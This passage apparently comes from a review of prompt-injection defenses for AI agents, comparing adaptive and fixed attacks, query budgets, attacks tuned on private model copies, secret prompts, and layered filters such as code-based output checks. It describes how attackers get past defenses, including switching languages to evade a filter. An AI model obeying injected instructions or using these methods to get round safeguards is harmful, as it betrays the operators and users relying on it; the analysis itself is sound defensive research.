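A low success rate under an adaptive attack can mean a strong defense or a weak attacker. *CoDeL*, which trains a defender for AI agents against an evolving attacker, reports an attack success rate of 8.1% on AutoDojo, a set of attacks that adapt to the defense under test, compared with 18.9% for Meta-SecAlign, the best competing defense. Nasr and colleagues broke Meta-SecAlign 96% of the time. The two tests may differ in more than the attacker, but a rate of 8.1% on AutoDojo does not guarantee that a defense would withstand their search. *CoER* (2026) provides a harder check by continuing to train the attacker after freezing the defender, and it also reports low attack success. Both defenses involve training a model, so these results provide little evidence about defensive prompts.

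The gap between fixed and adaptive attacks also varies. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) takes the most successful attack of each type on each defense. On a small Qwen model, the average success rate rose from 21.7% with fixed attacks to 41.8% with adaptive ones. On a Llama model, it rose by 11.5 points. Both increases are serious but far smaller than a jump from 1% to 99%.

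Sometimes the attack search fails completely. *RAISED* (2026) describes an attempt to test agent defenses with a published attack optimizer. In most cases, none of the attacks it tried earned any reward, so the optimizer had nothing to learn from. The paper rightly does not count this as a success for the defense.

### How strong should the attacker be?

Nasr and colleagues consider a defense robust only if it withstands the strongest available attacker, one who knows the defense and has a large computing budget. They say they are measuring only whether a defense can be broken, not how hard it is to break. In their view, a defense that a cluster of processors can break in 24 hours should not count as secure, because attackers can buy that much computing. They also point to image recognition, where simple variants of known attacks repeatedly broke published defenses.

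The other position is that most attackers copy known attacks rather than optimize against the defense. *RAISED* claims robustness only against injections written without reference to the defended model, and treats adaptive attack as a separate question. Even Nasr and colleagues accept that filters are useful against unsophisticated attackers. On this view, a prompt that makes attacks require ten times the resources is worth having even if attackers can break it.

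I think the second position is reasonable in principle, and that an operator should want to know how much effort an attack takes as well as whether one exists. But the position needs evidence that defensive prompts increase that effort, and the query counts from Nasr and colleagues are mostly evidence against that. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, the median successful search took 13 queries with no defense and 14 with either Spotlighting or Prompt Sandwiching. On Llama-3.3-70B, it took 14 with no defense, 14 with Spotlighting and 17 with Prompt Sandwiching. Retraining the same Llama model as MetaSecAlign raised the median to 37, and adding either prompt didn't change it.

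GPT-5 Mini is again the exception. The published medians exclude failed searches, and more than half of the searches failed when Spotlighting was used. If we count those failures, the typical scenario withstood all 800 queries, whereas without the prompt the attack succeeded within that limit in three-quarters of scenarios. A prompt can therefore greatly increase the number of queries an attacker needs on some models, but an operator has to measure the effect on the model in use.

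The chance of success with a given number of attempts depends heavily on the defended model. In the human contest, about 0.2% of submissions beat GPT-5 Mini with Prompt Sandwiching. If attempts were independent, someone with 80 submissions would succeed about 15% of the time, while two submissions against Gemini 2.5 Flash with Spotlighting would give a 68% chance. More recently, *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) reused the 80 AgentDojo scenarios with a budget of 25 queries. Its optimizer broke 6 of them, and an existing attack broke 2. The models and attackers differ from those in the earlier study, but these results show that a small query budget isn't always enough.

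An attacker can also get around a query limit by practicing elsewhere. The adaptive attack on GEPA's passage reached 64.6% on Kimi-K2.6 without a search on that model. *Transferable End-to-End Optimization for Indirect Long-Term Memory Poisoning in LLM Agents* (2026) tunes attacks entirely on the attacker's own copies of a system. When the copies differed from the real target, tuning took 15 to 28 rounds on average, none of which the victim could see or count. The attacks then worked 67% to 73% of the time with no defense and 41% to 66% with one, even though the attacker had not known about the defenses. A cap of 80 submissions per student would not stop a student who rented the same model and practiced on it privately, especially when the staff publish the prompt.

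Keeping the prompt secret may help somewhat, but not enough to depend on. Against MELON, one of the defenses that relies on a secret, the search succeeded 76% of the time without knowledge of the method and 95% with it.

### A prompt as one layer

If a prompt and a filter each stop 90% of attacks and their failures are independent, together they stop 99%. But an attacker who optimizes against both looks for attacks that both miss. Nasr and colleagues report that their attacks got past even several filters combined.

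A second layer is more useful when it doesn't depend on a model's reading of the same text. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) ran more than 20,000 attacks against nine defense setups that were protecting secrets, using an attacker that learned over hundreds of rounds. Every setup that relied on the model to protect itself eventually leaked. The only one that held used ordinary code to check each response before the user saw it, and it had no leaks in 15,000 attacks. Such a filter catches only what its rules define as a leak. The simple five-word filter that Jawad and Brunel tested looked strong until attackers asked for the answer in another language.

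*Composable Trust for Language Models* (2026) uses a defensive prompt only for what isn't covered by rules outside the model. These rules determine which text may authorize an action, and the paper proves that untrusted text can't change that determination. The prompt stopped 94% of fixed attacks and somewhat fewer adaptive ones. When it failed, the attacker could change the output, for example by turning it into a haiku, but could not authorize any action.

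This arrangement suits an assistant that sends email or moves money, where the dangerous actions are easy to list. It would help the essay grader much less. The grader is supposed to give high marks to some essays, so no outside rule can tell when an attacker has manipulated it into giving one. Unless a person reads the essay, the defense has to rely mostly on the prompt.
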